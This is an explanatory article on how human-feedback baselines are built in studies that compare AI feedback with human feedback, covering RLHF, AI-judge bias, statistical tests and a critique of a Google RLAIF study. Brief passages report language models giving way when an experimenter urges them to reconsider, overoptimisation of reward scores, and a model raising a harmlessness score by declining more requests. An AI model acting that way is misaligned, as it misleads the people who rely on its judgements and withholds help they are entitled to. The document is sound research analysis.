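# How human-feedback baselines are built in studies that compare AI feedback with human feedback

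## What a human-feedback baseline is and which claims rest on it

Developers of large language models train them partly on feedback, meaning judgements about which answers are good. At first nearly all of this feedback came from people. AI models now supply a large share of it, and many papers report that AI feedback equals or beats human feedback. The human side of each comparison is called the human baseline. It consists of the people who gave feedback, or whatever stood in for them, their instructions, the time they had and the way the researchers combined their answers. A weak human baseline can make even poor AI feedback look good.

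### How feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue a passage but often fails to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out three further steps that became standard. The resulting model was InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

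Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's examples covered about 13,000 prompts. Next, people compare answers that the model has produced. Each judgement that one answer is better than another is a preference label. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The developers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts. The reward model, not a person, scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

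The scores only estimate what people want. If the model is trained too hard to raise them, true quality falls while the scores keep rising, which is called overoptimisation. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its SFT version. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

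### One pair of answers and three places for a person

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with a girl the next day. In his own summary, he mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, says he is terrified and asks what to bring. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) wrote another summary, which describes a date with a girl he met a few days ago.

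To label a pair like this, one of the project's labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The labeller then compared them on a nine-point scale, marking which was better and how confident the choice was. Suppose the labeller picks the SFT model's summary. The reward model now has one more example to fit, and training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

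$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ is the summary the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two summaries' scores into the predicted probability that a labeller would pick $y_w$. $D$ is the set of labelled comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

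If the reward model scores both summaries equally, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss for this pair is 0.69. A two-point lead for the preferred summary cuts the loss to 0.13, while a two-point lead for the other summary raises it to 2.13. The formula has no term for who chose $y_w$, so researchers can easily swap a trained specialist, a hurried crowd worker or an AI model for one another.

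After reinforcement learning, the model's new summary of the same post mentions the cycling and the nerves. A person can compare that summary with the one the poster wrote. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that its answers win over many posts, and 50% means a tie. In this project, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback had a win rate of 61% against the posters' own summaries, while an SFT model ten times larger had a win rate of 43%.

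People may supply the training labels, judge the finished model, or supply the reference labels, which are the answers researchers treat as correct when they score annotators. Stiennon and colleagues used their own choices as reference labels. On a subset of comparisons, their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. An AI labeller can be scored the same way, but its "accuracy" is then its agreement with whoever supplied the reference labels.

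A paper can use real people in one of these places and a stand-in in another, so "human" means something different in almost every cell of the table below. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*. RLAIF is the same procedure as RLHF, except that an AI model supplies the labels or scores. They gave a model about ten written principles and asked it which of two answers fitted a principle better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), at Google, compared the two procedures directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model generate its own labels by searching for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another.

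| Study | Training labels | Reference labels | Judge of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | AI labels for harmlessness, crowd workers' labels for helpfulness | Comparisons that the researchers wrote and ranked | Crowd workers |
| Lee and colleagues | AI labels on one side, human labels from existing datasets on the other | The same existing human labels | Human evaluators |
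| Wen and colleagues, chat assistant | The model's own labels on one side, production-grade human labels on the other | None needed | The reward model of another AI model, Claude 4 Opus |

Having the same people label the training data and judge the results creates another problem. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do both, so a high win rate might have meant only that InstructGPT had learned those contractors' tastes. They checked this with a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate.

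### The choices that make up a human baseline

When a study uses people, the researchers have to decide whom to hire and how many. They also have to decide on the instructions, tools, time and pay, how to check the work, and how to combine the answers. Any of these choices can change the result.

The number of people who supplied feedback is less informative than it looks, because a few of them may have done much of the work. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, 56 contractors supplied data, but five of them supplied about half of it. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, which is unusual for crowd work. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), a review of 173 papers that used human evaluation, found a median of three evaluators per study. By contrast, *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes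 a study in which 20 workers labelled every sentence segment in each of two interfaces, for 127,080 labels in all.

Evaluation instructions can unintentionally put the human-feedback baseline at a disadvantage when they differ from the standard used to label its training data. Bai and colleagues compared their AI-trained models with models trained on older human labels. The crowd workers who produced those labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, but the workers who judged the new comparison had instructions to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless. Some of the AI side's advantage probably comes from that change. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the standard between training and evaluation. Their labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

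Letting people use AI tools can blur the line between human and AI feedback. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the human baseline came from 424 people on the recruitment platform Prolific, who could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. They averaged 18 items in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each, and were paid £15 an hour. Other studies pay by the task. The 2024 crowdsourcing study aimed at $10 an hour and paid 5 cents per task plus 17 cents for each estimated minute of reading, so just over half the tasks paid 22 cents. Workers paid this way earn more per hour by going faster. Stiennon and colleagues removed that incentive by paying by the hour regardless of output.

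Many papers don't report how much time their human participants had. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and only one of the 49 with a human baseline states a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to state at least the time and resources that human participants had. For full credit, a report must also describe how the testers motivated them, because people, like models, can score below their ability when testers make little effort to draw it out. The baseline is then artificially low.

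Quality control has long made a difference to human feedback. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI left it largely to an outside company, Scale AI. The authors and labellers agreed on the best of four summaries 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the labellers' data was worse than the authors' own. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers paid training, regular feedback and a shared chat room, and by dismissing the weakest.

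"Human performance" can mean one person's answer or the most common answer from a small group, and the group's answer is usually better. On comparisons with enough overlapping labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### Three claims that need different baselines

The most modest claim is that AI feedback is a cheaper substitute of similar quality. Lee and colleagues make this claim, reporting comparable performance at less than a tenth of the labelling cost. The right human baseline here is whatever labels a developer would otherwise buy, so ordinary crowd labels are a fair choice. Researchers should collect both kinds of label on the same items, state what each cost, and leave the final judging to people who supplied none of the labels. They also need enough comparisons to detect a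 difference that would matter, which a small study can easily miss.

A stronger claim is that AI labels are better than people's labels. Wen and colleagues report that their method outperforms training on crowdsourced human labels at picking the more helpful and harmless answer. The human training data had one annotation per item, and the reference label was the majority view of four people. The result therefore shows that a model trained on its own labels predicted the majority view better than a model trained on the choices of single annotators. Three or four annotations per training item might have narrowed the gap.

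A claim about people in general requires testing people near their best, with relevant knowledge, enough time, their usual tools and several answers combined. It also requires a reference label that neither the people nor the AI produced. In another test, Wen and colleagues asked which of two blog posts a man had written, and used the bloggers' self-reported gender as the reference label. The AI method reached 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for people. The reference label is sound, but the human estimate came from five annotators and 100 test items, on a task that few people ever practise.

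The largest claim is that AI oversight can replace people where people cannot check the work. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Wen and colleagues cite this problem when they write that high-quality human supervision is "difficult or impossible" to get for models with superhuman abilities. Bai and colleagues attached two conditions to the idea. The AI supervisor's ability has to keep pace with that of the system it supervises, and the supervisor has to remain aligned with the goals people intended. Showing that AI feedback beats crowd workers at judging Reddit summaries tests neither condition. There is also little practical experience to learn from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight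 protocols in production.

Testing this claim requires tasks that are hard for unaided people but whose answers the experimenters know from another source. The human baseline should include people working alone and people with the best AI help available, and the researchers should compare errors item by item. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 safety-relevant items and a vote among three raters. Unaided people scored 62.5% and the AI model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Although the model's average was higher, the people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and replacing the people with the model would lose all of those corrections. That share would probably be smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose datasets on which models do badly. The raters were also recruited from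 Prolific, and specialists might have caught more.

### Why weak baselines are common

Good human data is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract for preference labels as six weeks of weekly batches, and puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. Buyers often discard much of the early data, and they need to book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Labels are most useful when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so a team cannot buy one good dataset and keep using it as its models change.

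Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label costs less than one cent. At those prices, 30,000 labels cost about $30,000 or more from people and less than $300 from a model. Few academic groups can pay for experts at that scale, let alone several experts per item. A company deciding whether to switch to AI labels mostly wants to know how they compare with the human labels it already buys. Even Stiennon and colleagues, who had measured the gain from combining three labels, usually collected only one per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

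## What theory says about noisy people and biased AI judges

A human baseline is harder to beat when it combines several people's labels, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the difference. The same arithmetic explains how an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still be a poor replacement for them.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose each comparison has one better answer. Each person picks it with probability $p$ and an AI judge picks it with probability $q$. Suppose also that errors are independent, so one judge's mistake gives no clue about whether another is wrong. Any two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives these rates:

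$$A_{\text{person, person}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{AI, person}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Whether the AI is more accurate than the human baseline depends on how many people's answers the researchers combine. If each person is right with probability $p = 0.80$ and the AI with probability $q = 0.85$, two people agree 68% of the time, and the AI agrees with a person 71% of the time. The AI is more accurate than any one person, as these rates suggest. But a majority of three people is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.896$, which is higher than the AI's 0.85, and a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

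Subtracting one formula from the other gives $(2p-1)(q-p)$. At these values, a five-point lead in accuracy produces only a three-point lead in agreement. If errors are independent, equal agreement rates mean that the AI is about as accurate as one person, which supports replacing one annotator but not a panel. Some papers draw a broader conclusion. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed, and infers that AI judges can be a reasonably reliable stand-in for human evaluation. A single agreement rate, such as the 78% that Lee and colleagues report for Google's AI labeller, is even harder to interpret without knowing how often people agree on the same items.

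Real agreement rates give a rough check on the formulas. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each researcher was right about 84% of the time. A single labeller agreed with them 72% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 82%. A vote of three such labellers should then agree with a researcher 78% of the time, and the measured figure was 77%. The rates come from different sets of comparisons, so the close match may be partly luck.

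### Errors that people and AI share

Independence is often a poor assumption. If $c$ is the share of items that both the AI and the person get wrong, their agreement rate is $p + q - 1 + 2c$. With the same accuracies as before, they agree on 65% of items if they never make the same mistake and 95% if the person also makes all of the AI's mistakes. An AI that is right only 75% of the time can also reach 95% agreement if it repeats all of the person's mistakes and gets another 5% of items wrong. Models trained on human labels could easily learn people's mistakes, such as overrating long or confident answers.

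People also share errors. In the standard statistical model of preference labels, which Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the chance of picking the better answer depends on the difference in quality between the two, so everyone errs more on close pairs. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 65% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, and their agreement rate rises from 68% to 72.5%, but a majority of three is now right only 85.6% of the time, about level with the AI. Voting can even lower accuracy where most people are misled. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and only reference labels from outside the group can reveal the problem.

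### Noise and bias

Random mistakes make labels less informative without favouring either side. If a fraction $e$ of labels flip at random, the average difference between two options is multiplied by $1-2e$. Because random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, the information in each label falls to roughly $(1-2e)^2$ of its former value. At $e = 0.2$, 1,000 noisy labels are about as informative as 360 clean ones. The approximation works best when the two options are nearly tied, and the loss is greater when one is strongly preferred. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human annotators, flips some labels to imitate this noise.

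Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect by training two reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset after swapping a random share of the labels. In the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, swapping 10% of labels cut accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped labels in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger one, which had two billion parameters. For close comparisons, the formula predicts halving at 25%, between the two measured values.

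Wu also reversed the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller model then changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same share of labels was swapped at random. Reversing these labels introduces a bias rather than random noise, because every close pair gets the wrong label. Collecting more labels in the same way would repeat the error.

Suppose researchers want to estimate a model's win rate. An AI judge whose estimates are off by a fixed amount $b$ has an expected squared error of at least $b^2$, however many labels it gives. For $n$ unbiased people who give one label each, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one label. Win-or-lose labels have a variance of about 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%. If $b = 0.05$, more than 100 human labels therefore give a better estimate than any number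 of AI labels. If $b = 0.02$, it takes more than 625. This assumes that the target is what people on average prefer. If the target is something like factual accuracy, people may be biased too.

Real AI judges can have large biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, while the bias towards an answer's position was at most 0.04. Three models favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. These figures can't be used directly as values of $b$, because the error in an overall win rate also depends on how often the compared models' answers differ in style or length. But they suggest that the common precaution of randomising the order of answers removes one of the smaller biases.

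A judge's bias doesn't change the ranking of models if it is the same for every model, but it often varies between them. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a high agreement rate does little to rule out such variation. Suppose a judge agrees with the true labels on 85 of a model's 100 answers. If all 15 errors mark bad answers as good, the model's score is 15 points too high, and if they all mark good answers as bad, it is 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, the judge can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart. To rank models two points apart, it would have to agree with the true labels more than 99% of the time.

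The problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the models it scores. A better model disagrees with the judge mainly where the judge is wrong, so it loses marks for correct answers. Dorner and colleagues scored ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time. The resulting ranking was badly out of order.

### Why a tie does not show equality

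Many comparisons of human and AI feedback end with "no significant difference". Suppose a model trained on AI labels wins exactly half of 500 independent comparisons against a model trained on human labels. The 95% confidence interval is:

$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} = 0.50 \pm 0.044$$

The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45.6% to 54.4%. With 100 comparisons the interval would be about ±10 points, so a smaller study is more likely to find "no difference". If the same few people judge many of the pairs, the comparisons are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

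Non-inferiority tests, which are common in medicine, require evidence that the cheaper option is not much worse. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They call the AI side good enough only if the whole confidence interval for its win rate lies above 50% minus that margin. The 500 comparisons above would fail this test with a three-point margin. If the two models are equally good, the researchers need about 2,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing.

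### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply a similar idea to labelling. Their test is for cases where nobody has trusted reference labels, so it uses the other annotators as the reference. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the AI label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researchers set one person aside. On each item, they score how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and do the same for the AI. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label.
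3. They calculate $a$, the share of items on which the AI matches the others at least as well as the person does, and $h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether $a > h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the AI's lower cost. The suggested values are 0.2 against experts, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.1 against crowd workers.
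5. They repeat this for each person and adjust for the number of tests, since one of several may succeed by chance.
6. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The size of the allowance, $\varepsilon$, can decide whether the AI wins. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the AI on 90% of items, and the AI does at least as well as the expert on 75%. The expert is clearly better, but with enough items the AI wins at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It would lose at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues justify the larger allowance for experts by their cost and reliability. They also tell researchers to consider how much harm mistakes could do, which is often a lot in work that needs experts.

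The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight datasets. None passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, which both had expert annotators, although two models passed on SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples. When the researchers varied the allowance $\varepsilon$ for four of the models, nearly all passed on every dataset with values above 0.3, and nearly all failed on every dataset with values below 0.05. Newer models would probably do better, but a pass still means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

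The test also has the same problems as measures of agreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal AI under their scoring rule for categories always gives the majority label, so an AI that shares the group's mistakes gets credit for them. In SummEval, 89% of the human ratings for consistency were the top score. The model Mistral gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test on that criterion, even though its scores across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones.

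Weak annotators also make the test easier. In simulations, the AI needed fewer items to pass as the human labels became noisier. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this. They ask researchers to always report the human agreement rate, and to use a smaller allowance and more items when it is low. Even when nobody exploits this, passing shows only that the AI compares well with individual annotators. The AI with 85% accuracy in the earlier example could pass against people with 80% accuracy, although a majority vote of three of them would be more accurate than the AI.

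### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Another option is to keep some human labels and use them to correct the AI judge. If a judge favours long answers, it may be biased, or the long answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that without any trusted labels, the analyst's assumptions, not the data, determine how much of that preference is attributed to bias. It proposes checking those assumptions with a few trusted labels.

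With a random sample of human labels, the correction is straightforward. Dorner and colleagues analyse a method called prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the AI judge's score for an answer and $s$ is the human score, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The first term averages the AI's scores on $N$ answers. The second uses $n$ other answers, scored by both the AI and people, to estimate the AI's average error. Suppose the AI approves 72% of 10,000 answers. On 200 more, it approves 70% and people approve 64%. The AI's approval rate is six points too high, so the corrected estimate is 66%.

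The correction removes the bias, but its precision still depends on the human labels. Even with unlimited AI labels and the best weighting of the two sources, it reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between human and AI scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, $r^2$ cannot exceed one half, so an AI judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

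For example, say a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge rejects all ten bad answers and ten of the good ones. The judge agrees with the true scores 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are wrong. Here $r^2$ is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 1,800 human labels alone.

The proof assumes good-or-bad scores, human labels from a random sample, and an estimate that is right on average and does not model individual prompts. Applying the limit to judges weaker than the model they score also requires assuming that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. An AI judge can save more human labels where checking is much easier than answering, or where the judge is much stronger than the model. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges cut the number of human labels needed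 by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected AI judge can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, mostly when the judge is accurate and the true score is near 50%. The limit also applies when crowd workers stand in for experts, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who supplies the cheaper scores.

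Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend the correction from evaluation to training. Their main method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{AI}}$ is the usual training loss on AI-labelled pairs. The sum covers pairs with both kinds of label and subtracts the average change in loss from using the AI label instead of the human one. The weights $w_i$ adjust for differences between the answers in the two datasets.

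The method's guarantee holds only if both datasets have the same mix of prompts, the human-labelled answers cover the range of the AI-labelled ones, and human choices follow the standard preference model. The method also treats human labels as the target, so any bias in them remains. Part of the remaining error depends on the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate reduces that part as much as doubling the number of human labels. A second method does not assume that human choices follow the standard preference model.

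Xia and colleagues used deliberately biased AI judges that agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time. By default, target labels made up 20% of the data. On summarisation, the win rate against reference summaries was 71.8% with ordinary training on the mixed labels, 74.6% with the correction, and 81.6% with training on target labels alone. The correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. But the "human" labels for this task came from another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged these results. With a GPT model as the judge, the correction's gain was 2.2 points. The experiments show that a small set of trusted labels can partly correct a biased source, but they do not establish how well the method works with labels from real people.

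### Whether people have stable preferences

The theory so far treats a human label as a stable preference plus random error. Wu tested this assumption with an experiment on choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone replaces their choice with the option they rejected.

Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the participant to explain the choice. On four of these pages per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When Wu showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and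 accurate".

The result gives good reason to distrust explanations that people write after choosing. It is weaker evidence against the choices themselves, because each person had already chosen before the swap. In 34.5% of swapped cases, the written reason fitted the original answer and not the one on the screen, so some trace of the first preference remained. In 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. AI models first sorted these reasons, with manual checks. The study also hid the original pair, whereas many professional labelling tools keep both answers visible. A more direct test would ask people to judge the same pairs again some days later, which Wu leaves to future work.

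A better indicator of label quality from the same experiment is that the participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If the two sets of labels were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each annotator would be right about 67% of the time. An AI judge could beat such a baseline and still make many mistakes.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because AI models also sometimes accept a choice they didn't make. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models had given a choice without reasons, acceptance rose sharply in four of them, for example from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Models gave way far more often when the experimenter correctly stated their choice but openly urged them to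 reconsider, with the median model doing so 91% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the human result, because the models could still read their first answer and both options, while the people saw only the swapped answer.

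## Training experiments that compare human labels with AI labels

Developers care more about the models that labels produce than about how often the labels agree. The most direct test is to train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which model's answers are better. Lee and colleagues did this for summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation and giving harmless ones. People liked the two models equally on summaries and helpfulness, and rated the AI-trained model's answers harmless more often. But the researchers reused human labels from other companies' earlier projects and generated new AI labels.

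### Old human labels and a new AI labeller

For the human labels, Lee and colleagues reused about 92,000 comparisons of summaries from the OpenAI project by Stiennon and colleagues, and two Anthropic conversation datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with more than 40,000 training comparisons each. Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs of answers. The models trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so the AI labels came from a much stronger model than the ones being trained. Using the same pairs for both is a strength of the design, because any weakness in the old answers affects both sets of models.

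To label a pair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 Large instructions and both answers. For summaries and helpfulness, the model also wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2", repeated the process with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results. An AI label could therefore be split 0.6 to 0.4, while a human label gave all the weight to one answer. The graded labels probably gave AI feedback an advantage. In experiments with AI labels, Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones, at least when the labeller did not reason first.

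For the final evaluation, people ranked answers from the competing models on new prompts. Lee and colleagues report these win rates:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

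For harmlessness, raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful. The harmless rate was 88% for the RLAIF model, 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the SFT model. After correcting for length, the rates were 91%, 78% and 64%.

The length correction matters because people tend to prefer longer answers. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the RLAIF model, 161 from the RLHF model and 132 from the SFT model. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. On summaries, this removed more than half of the lead that the RLAIF and RLHF models each had over the SFT model. The researchers call the method imperfect because it assumes the curve captures the effect of length correctly.

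Models with equal win rates can have different strengths. In one post, a Reddit user had spent 5,000 kr on a computer and about 2,000 kr on a monitor without telling their mother. The RLHF summary gave both prices. The RLAIF summary gave the computer's price as 7,000 kr, but it also included the fact that some of the money came from a shared family card. The researchers noticed that the RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details and the RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, but a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference.

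### How much the tie shows

Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers across the experiments. Even if every set had gone into a single comparison, a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about ±2.2 points, or ±3.8 points with a third of the sets. The corrected 47% win rate on summaries is therefore compatible with both a tie and a clear advantage for human labels.

Win rates over SFT are also not very sensitive to label quality. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller. Its labels matched human ones 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. The resulting model still had a 68% win rate over SFT, not significantly below the 71% with PaLM 2 Large's labels, and after the length correction both figures were 59%. If such different labels lead to almost the same win rate, similar win rates for human and AI labels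 are weak evidence that the labels are equally good.

Direct comparisons between trained models can be more sensitive. The researchers trained two summarisers on AI labels from different prompts, one whose labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time and one whose labels agreed 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the summariser from the second prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Labels from that prompt produced a 67% win rate over SFT in this experiment and 71% in the main comparison, and this four-point difference between evaluations is larger than the gap between human and AI labels.

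### Choices that could have tilted the result

The AI side also had the advantage of prompt tuning. Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts per task and chose the one whose labels agreed best with a sample of the human labels. This tuning probably mattered, because in the prompt experiment a gain of 1.9 points in agreement was enough to produce a visibly better summariser. The human annotators' instructions were not tuned in this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic had written them long before. Lee and colleagues also used thousands of human labels to choose the prompts, so the AI labels were not fully independent of human ones.

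For summaries, the sample included only pairs on which the human annotator was confident. The researchers compare the AI labeller's 78% agreement on these pairs with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people on the OpenAI dataset. Confident choices are usually easier to match, so the comparison probably favours the AI labeller, though it does not affect the win rates.

The researchers also had to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, of each model to test. For each model, they shortlisted four checkpoints that scored well on its own reward model and used an AI judge to estimate how often each would beat the SFT model. They also read about a dozen answers themselves before choosing. If the judge's preferences were similar to PaLM 2 Large's, the researchers may have passed over an RLHF checkpoint that people would have liked better, which would favour the AI side. This is only a possibility.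 They used the same procedure for both sides, and reading answers themselves gave some protection against this bias.

The two summary reward models also had different starting points. The one for AI labels started from the SFT model, which had already learned to summarise Reddit posts, while the one for human labels started from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Each had the starting point that made it more accurate on held-out human labels. Starting from the SFT model raised the AI-label model's accuracy from 73.0% to 74.2%, but would have lowered the human-label model's from 79.3% to 78.7%. Language models would have to be trained with reward models from both starting points to show whether the choice changed the win rates, and in which direction.

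With these starting points, the human-label reward models predicted held-out human labels better on every task:

| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Part of this lead is automatic, because the training and test labels came from the same annotation projects. Still, it's puzzling that a reward model with an eight-point lead on helpfulness did not produce a better assistant. Accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in training. In the prompt experiment, the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the better summariser. Another possible explanation is that the human-label reward models learned habits of the original annotators that the final raters did not share, in which case the old labels would have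 put human feedback at a disadvantage. Testing this explanation would require the final raters, or people with the same instructions, to label some of the training pairs.

The harmlessness result is the only clear win for AI labels, but its design raises more doubts. The training labels record which of two answers is safer, while the evaluation asked whether each answer was harmless. Lee and colleagues made this change because many answers were equally safe, which made them hard to rank. The same difficulty affects training, because a person choosing between two equally safe answers gives an almost random label, while an AI labeller can give each answer a probability near 0.5. This could explain part of the 12-point gap, although the researchers did not test it.

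A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model can raise it by declining more requests, which could favour either side. Anthropic's old harmlessness labels had probably rewarded evasive answers, which should have helped the RLHF model. But the labels may be unreliable, since participants in Wu's experiment matched labels from the same Anthropic collection only 56.1% of the time. The model trained on AI labels may have scored higher on harmlessness because the human labels were poor, and carefully collected ones might have closed the gap.

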